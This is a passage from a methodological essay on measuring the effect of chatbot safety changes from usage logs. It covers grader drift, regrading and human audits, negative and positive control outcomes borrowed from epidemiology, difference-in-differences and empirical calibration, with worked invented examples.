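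In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, treating and safely storing drinking water reduced caregiver-reported diarrhoea in children by 36%. Caregivers might have under-reported illness to please the researchers, and random assignment does not prevent that. The researchers therefore also asked about skin rashes and ear infections, which cleaner water could not plausibly reduce, and found no fall in either. Arnold and colleagues point out that this check could miss under-reporting if caregivers understood that the water treatment was meant to prevent diarrhoea but not ear infections, and so under-reported only diarrhoea.

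*Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* states the general requirement, which is that the control must share the unmeasured factors that determine whether the outcome of interest gets detected. In usage logs, the answer depends on where the control comes from:

| Control | Shift in users | Change in which conversations the company keeps | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation began after midnight, from the timestamp | Can move | Can move | Does not move |
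| User's first message is abusive, from the same grader as harm | Can move | Can move | Can move |
| Grader's labels on a fixed set of old conversations | Does not move | Does not move | Can move |

Suppose that in both periods, 30% of conversations begin after midnight and 30% of first messages are abusive. If the grader's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% for both abuse and harm, the recorded rate of abuse falls from 24% to 18%, the same 25% drop as in recorded harm. The share of conversations that begin after midnight stays at 30%, so an analyst who looked only at the timestamps would miss the change in the grader.

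The graded control is more sensitive to logging changes but harder to interpret. If recorded abuse falls, users may have become more polite or the grader may be missing more abuse. Checking the timestamps and the fixed set helps separate these explanations. In this example, the two graded rates fell by the same proportion, which would allow a correction based on ratios, but a real grader's accuracy may change by different amounts for different labels.

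A graded control can also miss a change that affects only the harm label, such as a new definition of self-harm. Similarly, CyberTipline reports of online enticement almost tripled in 2024, from 186,000 to 546,000, while total reports fell by 43%. Using enticement as a control would not have revealed that bundling had reduced the total.

### Correcting for user mix leaves the error in place

Methods that correct for a shift in the user mix estimate what the harm rate would have been in the after period without the safety change, then subtract that estimate from the observed rate. If the observed rate comes from a new grader and the estimate is on the old grader's scale, the result is wrong even when the estimate is perfect.

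The earlier example of high-risk and low-risk users shows the size of the error. True harm was 20% before the safety change and 9% after it, and would have been 12% without it. If the grader's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% between the periods, with no false alarms, the recorded rate falls by 66%, from 16% to 5.4%.

A perfect correction for user mix replaces the 16% with 9.6%, which is what the old grader would have recorded for a true rate of 12%. The estimated reduction is then 44%, from 9.6% to 5.4%. The true reduction is 25%. In symbols, with s₀ and s₁ as the old and new sensitivities, the corrected difference is

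s₁ × E[Y1 | A = 1] − s₀ × E[Y0 | A = 1] = s₁ × (effect in the after period) + (s₁ − s₀) × E[Y0 | A = 1].

The last term does not depend on the safety change, so the analyst would have reported a 25% reduction even if the change had done nothing.

### Regrading, parallel grading and human audits

The simplest remedy is to run the new grader on stored conversations from before the change. In the example, it would record 12% for that period and 5.4% after the change. This 55% fall matches the fall in true harm, and the analyst can then correct for the shift in users. Pinterest records which model, prompt and policy produced each label, and periodically relabels old content so that periods remain comparable.

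The company can regrade only the conversations it still has. Users may have deleted some since, perhaps especially those about a crisis. The old labels provide a partial check. If the old grader's harm rate among the surviving conversations is close to its rate in the original sample, deletion probably hasn't distorted the comparison much.

A company can also run both graders on the same after-period conversations. In the example, the old grader would record 7.2%, which can be compared with the 16% it recorded in the before period. This only works while the old grader is available, and a company that rents its grader from another provider may lose access when the provider retires the model.

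If a new grader is uniformly more lenient or strict than the old one, a company can grade a small sample with both and multiply all the old rates by a conversion factor. But Zhang and Yang found that adjusting the overall scale removed less than 8% of the item-by-item variation in how scores had changed. They propose running about 200 trial gradings on a small set of test items before using a new grader. The company can recalibrate if only the general level of scores has changed. It should rescore the items if their ranking has changed, and it should not use the grader if the scores no longer distinguish between items.

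Regrading and parallel grading remove differences between graders, but neither helps if the same grader makes different errors on the old and new models' responses. In that case, the company needs people to label a sample from each period so that it can estimate the grader's error rates separately for each. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of cases changes, if the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is truly good or bad. Fiedler's results suggest that a company shouldn't assume that condition holds when the model has changed.

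Common outcomes need relatively few human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. Rare harms need a different approach. A random sample of 10,000 harmless responses would contain about ten false alarms at 99.9% specificity and five at 99.95%, a difference that chance could easily hide.

Having people review the flagged responses is more efficient. In the rare-harm example, reviewing all 108 flags per 100,000 responses would remove the false alarms from the rate and leave the 8 real cases. The company would still need to estimate how many cases the grader missed. It could have people check a sample of unflagged responses, picking those with a high score on a separate risk measure more often and weighting the results to correct for this, as in Pinterest's sampling.

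Human reviewers' standards can drift too. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI did not always agree, so a different panel could produce a different rate. The same reviewers should label conversations from both periods in random order, without knowing the dates or which model replied.

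## Using a negative control outcome to detect bias

Regrading and human audits can correct errors in how a company records harm, but they can't show that high-risk users have left. A negative control outcome is a check for such hidden shifts. The idea comes from laboratory experiments, where a biologist testing whether a drug kills bacteria will also treat one dish with only the liquid that carries the drug. If those bacteria die too, something other than the drug is killing them. Researchers also look at outcomes that the treatment could not affect, because a change in one of them points to a fault in the experiment.

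Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularised the term "negative control outcome" in epidemiology with their 2010 paper *Negative Controls: A Tool for Detecting Confounding and Bias in Observational Studies*. Epidemiologists often can't choose who receives a treatment, but they can repeat their analysis with an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. If the treatment still appears to affect that outcome, something is wrong with the comparison.

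### Flu vaccines and deaths before the flu season

Observational studies used to report that flu vaccination halved older people's risk of dying in winter from any cause. Simonsen, Reichert and colleagues explained in *Impact of Influenza Vaccination on Seasonal Mortality in the US Elderly Population* that this was hard to reconcile with national trends. The share of older Americans who got the vaccine rose from 15–20% before 1980 to 65% in 2001, but estimates of flu-related deaths in that age group also rose.

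One possible explanation was that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested this by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people before, during and after each flu season, using eight years of records on 72,527 people aged 65 and over in Washington state. A flu vaccine can't prevent deaths when flu isn't circulating, so deaths outside the season served as a negative control outcome.

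| Period | Relative risk of death (95% interval) | Relative risk of hospitalisation for pneumonia (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

A relative risk of 0.56 means that vaccinated people's risk of death during flu season was 44% lower than unvaccinated people's. Their risk was already 61% lower before the season began, when the vaccine had little or no flu to prevent. The researchers concluded that vaccinated people were healthier to begin with, and that this bias was large enough to account for the whole difference during the season. Without the other two rows, that difference would have looked like strong evidence for the vaccine.

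They also adjusted for the diagnoses in people's medical records. This moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods, so the records evidently did not capture the difference in health that was biasing the estimates. Adjusting AI logs for the topic of a conversation but not for the user's distress can fail in the same way.

*Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* covered about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, Canada, over six flu seasons, and the vaccine again appeared more protective before the season than during it.

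*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, recounts two objections to using deaths outside the flu season as a control. Nichol and colleagues pointed out that frail people often get vaccinated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the result arises because frail people skip the vaccine. Hak and colleagues suggested that some flu circulates in the months around the season and that an infection can raise the risk of death for months afterwards. If so, the vaccine could prevent some deaths in the control periods, but this doesn't easily explain why the protection was greatest before the season.

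The review also describes a reanalysis by Wong and colleagues that used nearly random variation in who got vaccinated. The apparent benefit outside the season disappeared, which supports the view that the benefit came from differences between the two groups.

### What makes a control valid

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control outcome, W. The treatment must have no effect on W, directly or indirectly. W must also share the sources of bias that affect the main outcome. For a safety change, this means W should depend on the same hidden differences between periods as the harm rate does.

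The first condition removes the effect term from the decomposition of a before-and-after difference. If W0 is the value that W would take without the safety change, then W equals W0 in both periods, and

E[W | A = 1] − E[W | A = 0] = E[W0 | A = 1] − E[W0 | A = 0].

The right-hand side is bias, so any difference in W beyond chance means that the two periods are not comparable for W. The second condition makes this relevant to harm. Without it, either W or the untreated harm rate could change while the other stayed the same.

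Knowing how the system works can provide good evidence for the first condition. The second is harder to support because it concerns unrecorded causes. Bots and colleagues call the assumption of shared bias untestable, and cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which included a justification for the assumption.

### Running the test on the invented example

In the earlier example of high-risk and low-risk users, W is whether a conversation began after midnight. As the high-risk share fell, the share of conversations that began after midnight dropped from 30% to 20%. Untreated harm also dropped by 8 points, but the analyst cannot see that drop.

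Suppose the company has 10,000 independent conversations from each period. The standard error of the difference in W, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0061,

or 0.61 percentage points. A fall of 10 points is about 16 standard errors. Analysts usually treat anything beyond about two as unlikely to be chance, so this test would clearly detect the shift.

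The calculation treats each conversation as independent, but one person may have dozens of conversations, all after midnight. If that person leaves, those conversations disappear together, so the true margin of error is wider than the calculated one.

Allowing for repeated conversations by the same users can greatly increase the standard error. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used public datasets of real conversations to study how people react when a chatbot refuses a request. In one dataset of about 30,000 conversations with GPT-3.5, this correction made the standard error 6.55 times as large. The same correction in the invented example would reduce 16 standard errors to 2.5. That dataset had only about three conversations per user on average, so a few very heavy users probably account for much of the increase.

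### Candidate controls in AI usage logs

No published study appears to use a negative control outcome on the usage logs of a deployed AI system. The case for doing so rests on reasoning from epidemiology, and nobody has shown how well the method works on real logs.

The nearest published work uses simulated users. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had language models play users of a given age and sex. In one set of experiments, these users talked to an AI agent that was told to be either positive or negative about a book or film. The researchers then asked the simulated users about characteristics such as race, citizenship and politics, which a chat about a book would not change in a real person. For many of the models, the answers depended on which agent the user had talked to. The two groups had become different simulated people, so comparing their opinions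 would not isolate the agent's effect.

Lin and colleagues also found that choosing a control involves a trade-off. For some models in the book experiment, answers to demographic questions barely differed between the two groups, even though the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added detail to each user's description. Those questions were probably not sensitive enough to detect the shift. Questions closer to the topic are more sensitive, but the agent may influence the answers. The same trade-off applies to controls in usage logs.

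#### The severity of a user's first message

The severity of the user's first message reflects how distressed the user is, and no reply in the same conversation can have influenced it. This makes it a promising control, provided the company scores both periods with the same version of its grader.

However, replies in earlier conversations may affect who comes back and what they write. Kireyev's study gives some evidence of how users react to a stricter model. Chatbots sometimes refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one, and Kireyev used this variation to estimate the effect of a refusal. Refusals made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate. The other six showed no clear effect.

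These results concern whether people continue a conversation, not whether they return another day. Kireyev also warns that the datasets overrepresent enthusiasts and testers. But if refusals also discourage people from returning, a stricter model could make first messages milder by driving away the people who write the most severe ones.

A stricter model could also increase the number of severe first messages in the logs, even if no user is more distressed than before. In the GPT-3.5 dataset, users retried or escalated the request in 78% of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal. If people open new conversations to retry, their retries will add severe first messages to the logs.

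An analyst can reduce these problems by keeping only each person's first conversation in each period. If the after period starts when the new model launches, people will not have used the model before that conversation, although they may have read about it. This also removes repeated conversations by the same person within a period. But someone who writes every day then counts no more than someone who writes once, so the test could miss a change in how often distressed people use the system.

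The analyst also has to include all traffic, because routing severe conversations to a different model makes first messages in the default model's logs milder. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in comparisons between models. If a company sends its hardest queries to a larger model, that model can appear to perform worse than a smaller one.

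#### Harms that the change did not target

A company that updates its model to respond better to suicidal users could check whether harmful answers about weapons also became less common. The main danger is that the update made the model more cautious on every subject. Harmful answers about weapons would then become less common because of the update, and the analyst would mistake a real benefit for bias. Retraining can affect a model's answers on any subject, so this control is hard to defend for a model update. It is more suitable for a filter that acts only on conversations about self-harm.

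The company can partly check this by running the old and new models on the same stored messages about weapons. If the new model gives fewer harmful answers, the control is invalid. If the rates are about the same, the control is more credible, although the new model could still affect which users return.

The control may also be irrelevant. People who ask about weapons may have little in common with people in distress, and either group can grow or shrink without the other. A harm closer to suicide, such as bad advice about eating disorders, probably shares more of the hidden causes, but the update is also more likely to affect it.

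#### Complaints about something else

A company could also track complaints about billing or failed logins. A change in how a chatbot discusses suicide has no obvious way to cause a payment error, so this control seems to meet the first condition easily.

But the safety change could affect billing complaints indirectly. Paying users who dislike a more cautious model may cancel their subscriptions and then argue about refunds, which would increase billing complaints. These users may also become more willing to complain about everything else.

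The second condition is a bigger problem. Billing complaints depend on prices, outages and how easy the complaint form is to find, which have little to do with how many users are in distress. So they are a poor control for most harms, even when the safety change does not affect them.

For a retrained model, measures of what users do before they see a reply are generally safer negative controls than measures of the replies. One example is the time of a user's first conversation. Another is harm to the same users in an earlier period, which analysts often use to correct an estimate. Even the time of day can fail as a control if the safety change encourages people to end long late-night sessions, because they may then start fewer conversations after midnight.

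### When the control moves

If a valid control moves by more than chance can explain, the two periods differ in a way that the safety change did not cause. The company should not then present the simple before-and-after difference as the effect of the change. It still does not know how large the bias in the harm rate is.

In the flu study, both control periods reveal bias, but correcting for it directly can go badly wrong because the two periods lead to opposite conclusions about the vaccine. If an analyst takes the relative risk before the season as the size of the bias, the corrected estimate is 0.56 / 0.39, or 1.44, which implies that vaccination raised the risk of death by 44%. Using the relative risk after the season gives 0.56 / 0.74, or 0.76, which implies that vaccination lowered the risk by 24%.

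The treatment may still work. *Enhanced Estimates of the Influenza Vaccination Effect in Preventing Mortality*, another observational study, found that vaccination reduced older people's deaths from all causes by 16% on average. Earlier studies had found a 50% reduction, but a 16% reduction would still prevent one death for every 328 people vaccinated.

A negative control outcome can also change for reasons that don't affect harm. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that measurement errors, missing data or the way people enter a study can produce the same signal as confounding. In usage logs, the share of conversations after midnight could rise because the company recorded the wrong time zone for some users, which wouldn't change the harm rate.

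Large samples make it easy to detect differences that are too small to matter. With a million independent conversations per period, a fall in W from 30% to 29.8% is about three standard errors. In the invented example, a shift in users that moved W by 0.2 points would move untreated harm by 0.16 points, which is trivial compared with the observed fall of 11 points.

Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which source of bias a control should detect, the expected direction of the bias and what will count as a null result. In the invented example, the analyst would predict that a loss of high-risk users lowers both W and harm. If W rises instead, that explanation is wrong or incomplete. Without a prediction, the analyst could easily make up an explanation for either result after seeing the data.

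The analyst can also use the control to test an adjustment. If W falls by 10 points but the fall disappears when the analyst compares conversations with the same purpose, differences in purpose probably explain the shift in W. If W still falls, the recorded purposes don't fully account for the shift. In the flu study, the difference in the control outcome remained after the researchers adjusted for diagnoses.

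### When the control stays still

A negative control outcome that doesn't change is weaker evidence against bias than it seems. The table gives four versions of the control outcome, W, for the invented example. In every row, the high-risk share falls from 50% to 25%, so the hidden bias in the harm rate is 8 points.

| Control | Rate of W, high-risk and low-risk conversations | Overall rate of W, before and after | Expected size of change, in standard errors |
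|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly related to risk | 50% and 10% | 30% to 20% | 16 |
| Weakly related to risk | 31% and 29% | 30% to 29.5% | 0.8 |
| Unrelated to risk | 30% and 30% | 30% to 30% | 0 |
| Strongly related, with an offsetting shift | 50% and 10% before; 50% and 23% after | 30% to 30% | 0 |

The loss of high-risk users does lower the rate of the weakly related control, but 10,000 conversations per period are too few to detect the change. The company would need about 130,000 per period for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point fall. Collecting more data would not help with the unrelated control, because its rate does not depend on the mix of users.

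In the last row, exams might lead low-risk students to use the chatbot late at night, replacing the after-midnight conversations lost when high-risk users left. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that opposing biases can cancel like this in the control, leaving it near zero while the main result is still biased.

A control can also reflect one hidden difference but not another. Suppose the number of distressed users stays the same, but those at greatest risk move to a competitor. The untreated harm rate would fall, but the share of conversations after midnight may not change if distressed users keep similar hours whatever their level of risk.

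Finding no change in the control outcome W is more informative if the company knows how strongly W responds to a shift in users. Suppose people label a sample of conversations from each period and find that W is at least 20 points more common in high-risk conversations than in low-risk ones. Suppose also that untreated harm is at most 32 points more common in high-risk conversations. Any change in the share of high-risk conversations then changes untreated harm by at most 1.6 times as much as it changes W.

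With 10,000 independent conversations per period and no observed change in W, the 95% interval for the change is about 1.3 points either side of zero. The bias from a change in the high-risk share is therefore unlikely to exceed about 2 points, which is too small to explain an 11-point fall in harm. This reasoning depends on how accurate the labels are, and it covers only the shift between these two types of user.

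Penning de Vries and Groenwold make the same general point about statistical power. A study may be large enough to detect a small change in the control but still miss a large bias in the main outcome, if the hidden difference affects that outcome much more strongly. Analysts therefore need to judge a change in W by how much bias in the harm rate could accompany it.

Using several controls may not solve these problems. Bots and colleagues say it is unclear whether more controls help, and warn that averaging results that point in opposite directions can make it look as if there is no bias. They describe a proposal to rank controls in advance by how likely each is to meet the assumptions. For a model update, a company might put the severity of first messages at the top, then harmful answers about weapons, then billing complaints.

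### Positive controls

A positive control is a comparison where the analyst knows there is an effect and checks whether the method finds it. *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from OHDSI, a network of health-data researchers, recommends testing a study design on questions with known answers, including both positive and negative controls.

Positive controls are useful because negative controls can miss errors that hide a real effect. In the earlier example of a grader with many false alarms, halving the true harm lowered the recorded rate by only 4%. The grader was equally inaccurate in both periods, so a negative control scored by the same grader might not have changed. An analyst who saw the unchanged control and the 4% fall could have concluded that the safety change barely worked.

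A positive control would have revealed the problem. An analyst could have people review the flags to confirm which cases are real, then remove half of those cases from a copy of the logs. The recorded rate would fall by only about 4%, showing that the measure barely changes even when confirmed harm is halved.

Health researchers create similar tests by adding invented cases to their data. As Bots and colleagues explain, if a drug has no effect on some outcome, researchers can double the number of cases among people who took it and check whether their method finds a doubled risk. This assumes that the invented cases have the same measurement errors as the real ones. The test also can't show that the method handles confounding that was absent from the original data.

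A company can also use a known shift in traffic to check whether its negative control is sensitive enough. Anthropic found that people ask Claude for emotional support more often at weekends than on weekdays. A control meant to track the number of distressed users should probably differ between weekdays and weekends too. If it doesn't, then finding no change in it after a safety change is weak evidence that the mix of users stayed the same. Time of day is a poor control to test this way, since people also stay up later at weekends for reasons unrelated to distress.

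## Correcting the estimate by assuming equal bias

When a valid control has moved, an analyst may want to use the size of the movement to correct the harm estimate. The simplest correction assumes that hidden shifts moved untreated harm by exactly as much as they moved W:

E[Y0 | A = 1] − E[Y0 | A = 0] = E[W | A = 1] − E[W | A = 0].

This correction assumes that the bias in the before-and-after comparison equals the change in the negative control outcome, W, which the analyst can calculate from the logs. The corrected estimate is the change in harm minus the change in W.

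In the invented example of high-risk and low-risk users, harm fell from 20% to 9% and W fell from 30% to 20%. The correction assumes that harm would also have fallen by 10 points without the safety change, to 10%, which leaves 1 point as the estimated effect of the change. Harm would actually have fallen to 12%, so the change lowered it by 3 points. The corrected estimate is much closer to the truth than the uncorrected 11 points, but it implies that the change prevented a tenth of the harm when it prevented a quarter.

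### Difference-in-differences

Economists often make this correction under another name. Difference-in-differences compares a group that a change reached with a group that it did not reach, both before and after. Suppose a company turns on a new filter for conversations in English only, with these made-up harm rates:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (filter turned on) | 20% | 9% | −11 points |
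| Other languages (no filter) | 16% | 8% | −8 points |
| Gap | +4 points | +1 point | −3 points |

Harm was 4 points more common in English before the filter existed and 1 point more common in the after period. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one gives an effect of −3 points, whereas the later gap alone would suggest that the filter had increased harm.

*On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding as a generalization of difference-in-differences* (Sofer, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) shows that the earlier harm rate is a negative control outcome. The filter can't affect harm from before it was turned on, and the hidden differences between the two groups probably affected harm then too. Difference-in-differences relies on "parallel trends", the assumption that harm would have changed by the same number of points in both groups without the filter. This is the equal-bias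 assumption applied to groups instead of periods. The assumption is easier to defend here than for a control like time of day, because the earlier and later outcomes are the same kind of harm.

Unlike a staged rollout, a launch to everyone at once leaves no group unreached, even temporarily. Newsome, Daniel and colleagues (2021), in *Using Negative Control Outcomes and Difference-in-Differences Analysis to Estimate Treatment Effects*, faced this problem with ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that became available in the UK in 2012 and that almost every eligible patient took. To estimate how the 467 eligible patients would have fared without the drug, the researchers used 7,977 patients whose mutations made them ineligible. They estimated that ivacaftor raised lung function by about 6.5 percentage points in the first year. A randomised trial in patients aged 12 and over found a gain of 10.5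 points after 48 weeks, but it covered different patients, so the gap does not show that the correction failed.

The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is traffic that the launch left out, such as business accounts that still use the old model. The correction then assumes that, without the launch, harm on business and personal accounts would have changed by the same number of points. This assumption is doubtful if, say, a school holiday changes who uses the personal accounts.

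Splitting the users who got the change into two groups does not solve the problem. *Difference-in-Differences*, an online textbook chapter, warns that when an event reaches everyone, the same arithmetic estimates a different quantity. If an update lowers harm by 5 points among heavy users and 2 points among light users, comparing the two groups gives the 3-point difference between the effects, even under parallel trends. The update's effect on either group could be much larger than such a difference.

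### Why the answer depends on the scale

An analyst could instead assume that hidden shifts change both outcomes by the same proportion. In the invented example, W fell by a third, so untreated harm would have fallen by a third as well, from 20% to 13.3%. A third option is to assume that the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) changed by the same factor. These assumptions give different answers from the same data:

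| Assumption | Untreated harm in the after period | Estimated effect | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 20% | −11 points | 55% |
| Equal change in points | 10% | −1 point | 10% |
| Equal proportional change | 13.3% | −4.3 points | 33% |
| Equal change in odds | 12.7% | −3.7 points | 29% |
| Truth | 12% | −3 points | 25% |

The correct adjustment depends on how strongly the hidden shift affects each outcome. Harm is 32 percentage points more common in high-risk conversations than in low-risk ones, and W is 40 points more common, so any change in the high-risk share moves harm 0.8 times as much as it moves W. Subtraction uses a multiplier of 1, while proportional scaling uses 0.67 because harm started at 20% and W at 30%. The analyst can't calculate the correct multiplier of 0.8 directly because the logs don't record which conversations are high-risk.

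With slightly different controls, either method could have been exactly right. Subtraction would have worked if W had occurred in 42% of high-risk conversations and 10% of low-risk ones, because the gap would then be 32 points, the same as for harm. Proportional scaling would have worked if the rates had been 45% and 5%, because W, like harm, would then be nine times as common among high-risk users. The analyst can't tell from the recorded rates alone which of these conditions holds.

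Subtraction is especially hard to defend when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Williams and colleagues found unsafe self-harm responses at a rate of about 5 per 100,000. If a control fell from 30% to 29.9%, or by 100 per 100,000, subtraction would predict a harm rate below zero. Proportional scaling would predict almost no change in harm. That may be right, but it could also be badly wrong, because the few users at greatest risk could all leave without noticeably changing a control that occurs in 30% of conversations.

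Outcomes in different units raise a similar problem. Sofer and colleagues studied whether four weeks of exposure to black carbon, a component of air pollution, raised a blood marker of inflammation in 1,727 US veterans. Their control was body mass index, which is unlikely to change in four weeks but probably shares hidden causes with inflammation. Subtracting the control's association with black carbon from the marker's barely changed the result, because the control took much smaller values than the marker on the scale they used. An analyst who missed this could have mistaken the small correction for evidence of little bias.

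One remedy is to rescale the control's movement before subtracting it. The simplest version of Sofer and colleagues' method multiplies that movement by the ratio of the two outcomes' standard deviations, which measure how much each outcome varies. This removes the effect of the units but still assumes that the hidden cause moves both outcomes by the same number of standard deviations.

Subtraction can also work when the control responds differently to each hidden cause. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show this with two hidden causes, one of which affects the control too strongly and the other too weakly. The correction is exact if the two errors cancel, but an analyst would rarely have grounds to expect that.

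### When proportional scaling is right

Proportional scaling is the right correction when a shared grader's sensitivity falls by the same proportion for both outcomes. In the earlier example of abusive first messages, the grader had no false positives, but its sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, so recorded abuse fell by a quarter, from 24% to 18%. Now suppose the safety change also lowers true harm from 20% to 15%.

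The recorded harm rate falls from 16% to 9%, a reduction of 44%. Scaling the old rate down by a quarter, as for abuse, gives 12%, the rate the new grader would have recorded without the safety change. The fall from 12% to 9% is a reduction of 25%, which is correct. Subtraction would give an expected rate of 10%, and therefore a reduction of only 10%.

The correction recovers the percentage reduction in harm but not the reduction in percentage points. True harm fell by 5 points, while the corrected estimate is a fall of 3. The correction also fails if the grader's sensitivity falls more for one label than the other, or if false alarms make up much of either rate.

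An analyst with data from several earlier periods can check whether harm and the control moved in proportion before the safety change. *Concerns in DID*, a section of an online textbook, describes a similar test for difference-in-differences, in which the ratio between two groups should stay constant until the treatment begins. It recommends testing how much the result depends on this assumption even when the earlier ratios look stable. A chatbot may get a new grader on the same day as a new model, so an analyst can learn little about the resulting shift from a stable ratio in earlier months.

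### Matching whole distributions

Sofer and colleagues also developed a correction that does not depend on the units of either outcome. It builds on the changes-in-changes model, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens published in 2006 as an alternative to difference-in-differences. The method compares positions within a distribution, such as the 40th percentile, instead of averages.

Suppose a company scores the severity of users' first messages (the control) and the harmfulness of the chatbot's replies. These invented scores for five users in each period are in order from lowest to highest:

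| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Control, before | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 |
| Harm, before | 0, 1, 2, 5, 12 | 4 |
| Control, after | 10, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 22 |
| Predicted untreated harm, after | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 | 1.6 |

To fill in the last row, the analyst takes each control score from the after period and finds its rank in the before period. For example, a control score of 40 ranked fourth of five in the before period, and the fourth harm score in that period was 5, so the predicted harm score for that user is 5. Repeating this for all five scores gives an average prediction of 1.6. The estimated effect is the observed average harm score in the after period minus 1.6.

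The prediction falls from 4 to 1.6 because the most severe messages have disappeared and the highest harm score accounted for most of the total. Subtracting the control's 8-point fall would give an impossible score of −4, while scaling in proportion to the control would give 2.9. Taking logarithms of either set of scores, or transforming them in any other way that keeps their order, would not change how the method matches them.

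The equal-bias assumption now applies to the hidden causes instead of the average scores. Sofer and colleagues call this stricter version "distributional equi-confounding". It requires the hidden cause of harm to have the same distribution as the hidden cause of the control within each group, or within each period for a before-and-after comparison. This holds if the same hidden quantity drives both outcomes. Untreated harm and the control must also rise steadily with their hidden causes, though the rates can differ.

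This is still a demanding assumption. In the model, the hidden quantity and the recorded characteristics together determine the untreated harm score, which rules out separate influences on harm and the control. If distress and loneliness affect the two scores differently, for example, ranking users by one score may not reproduce the relevant shift in the other. Penning de Vries and Groenwold found cases where simple subtraction is exactly right but the distributional method is considerably biased.

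The control scores in the after period also have to fall within the range of those in the before period. If some users write more severe messages in the after period than anyone did earlier, the analyst has no past harm score to match with them. Sofer and colleagues found in simulations that their estimates became biased when this condition failed, unless they also assumed that the two outcomes' distributions had the same shape.

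The method needs detailed scores, so it does not work with yes-or-no labels. In the example of high-risk and low-risk users, the formula just returns W's rate after the change, which is 20%. That happens to equal the harm rate before the change, so the analyst would conclude that there was no bias.

### Calibrating with many controls

A single control is unlikely to have exactly the same bias as the harm outcome, so empirical calibration uses dozens of comparisons where the true effect is zero to estimate how large the bias tends to be. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues proposed the method for drug safety studies in *Interpreting observational studies* (2014).

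The analyst runs the same comparison on every control and records the logarithm of each ratio, so that no change is zero. Some of the spread in these results is due to chance. The analyst estimates that part from the standard errors and attributes the rest to bias, which the method assumes follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a new estimate y with standard error s, the calibrated test statistic is

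z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

An ordinary test sets both μ and σ to zero. Collecting more data shrinks s but leaves σ unchanged, so a huge sample can't make up for a biased comparison.

In the invented example, the measured harm rate fell to 0.45 of its earlier level. With 10,000 independent conversations per period, the ordinary 95% interval for the reduction is 52% to 58%, which excludes the true 25%. Suppose the controls give μ = −0.2 and σ = 0.35, meaning that the rates of outcomes the safety change could not affect typically fell by 18%, but the changes varied widely. The calibrated estimate is then a 45% reduction, with an interval from a 72% reduction to a 10% increase. This interval includes the true reduction, but it also includes no effect. The calculation assumes that the bias does not depend on the size of the true effect.

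#### Published results

Schuemie and colleagues tested their method in 2014 by reproducing three drug safety analyses with similar databases. They then repeated each analysis with drugs that, as far as anyone knew, did not cause the outcome. Only about 5% of these results should have been statistically significant.

| Analysis | Significant before calibration | Significant after calibration |
|---|---|---|
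| Liver injury, comparing groups of patients | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Stomach and gut bleeding, comparing cases with controls | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 |
| Stomach and gut bleeding, comparing periods within patients | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

In the liver analysis, individual drugs had large biases in both directions, which an analyst would have missed by looking only at the average bias, which was close to zero. After calibration, the tuberculosis drug isoniazid still had a significant association with liver injury. The antidepressant sertraline no longer had a significant association with bleeding, although the two analyses had given an odds ratio of 2.2 and an incidence rate ratio of 2.1 before calibration.

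They also estimated that at least 54% of significant findings in the abstracts of similar studies would lose significance after calibration. This figure is less certain than the results in the table because they assumed a spread of bias for those studies instead of measuring it with controls.

Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) extended the method to confidence intervals in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*. They reproduced four analyses of bleeding risk, each with 50 negative control outcomes such as ingrowing nails. A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but the original intervals did so for only 30% to 88% of the negative controls, depending on the analysis. After calibration, the range was 92% to 98%. Calibration made the intervals much wider for an analysis that had not adjusted for differences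 between patients, but barely changed them for one that had carefully matched patients.

Calibrating a confidence interval requires an assumption about how bias varies with the true effect. OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals* warns that assuming constant bias fails when a method pulls estimates towards zero. A grader that raises many false alarms pulls estimates towards zero.

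Calibration also typically makes a study miss more true effects, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*. A company could therefore make a safety change that works and still be unable to show from its logs that it does.

#### Whether the controls resemble the harm outcome

The main objection is that the controls may not have the same kind of bias as the outcome of interest. Calibration requires the biases to be "exchangeable", the term used in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, but not identical. The analyst must have no reason to expect the bias in the harm rate to be larger or smaller than a typical control's, or in a different direction. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen stress in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that the method also depends on bias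 following a normal distribution whose mean and variance the analyst can estimate correctly.

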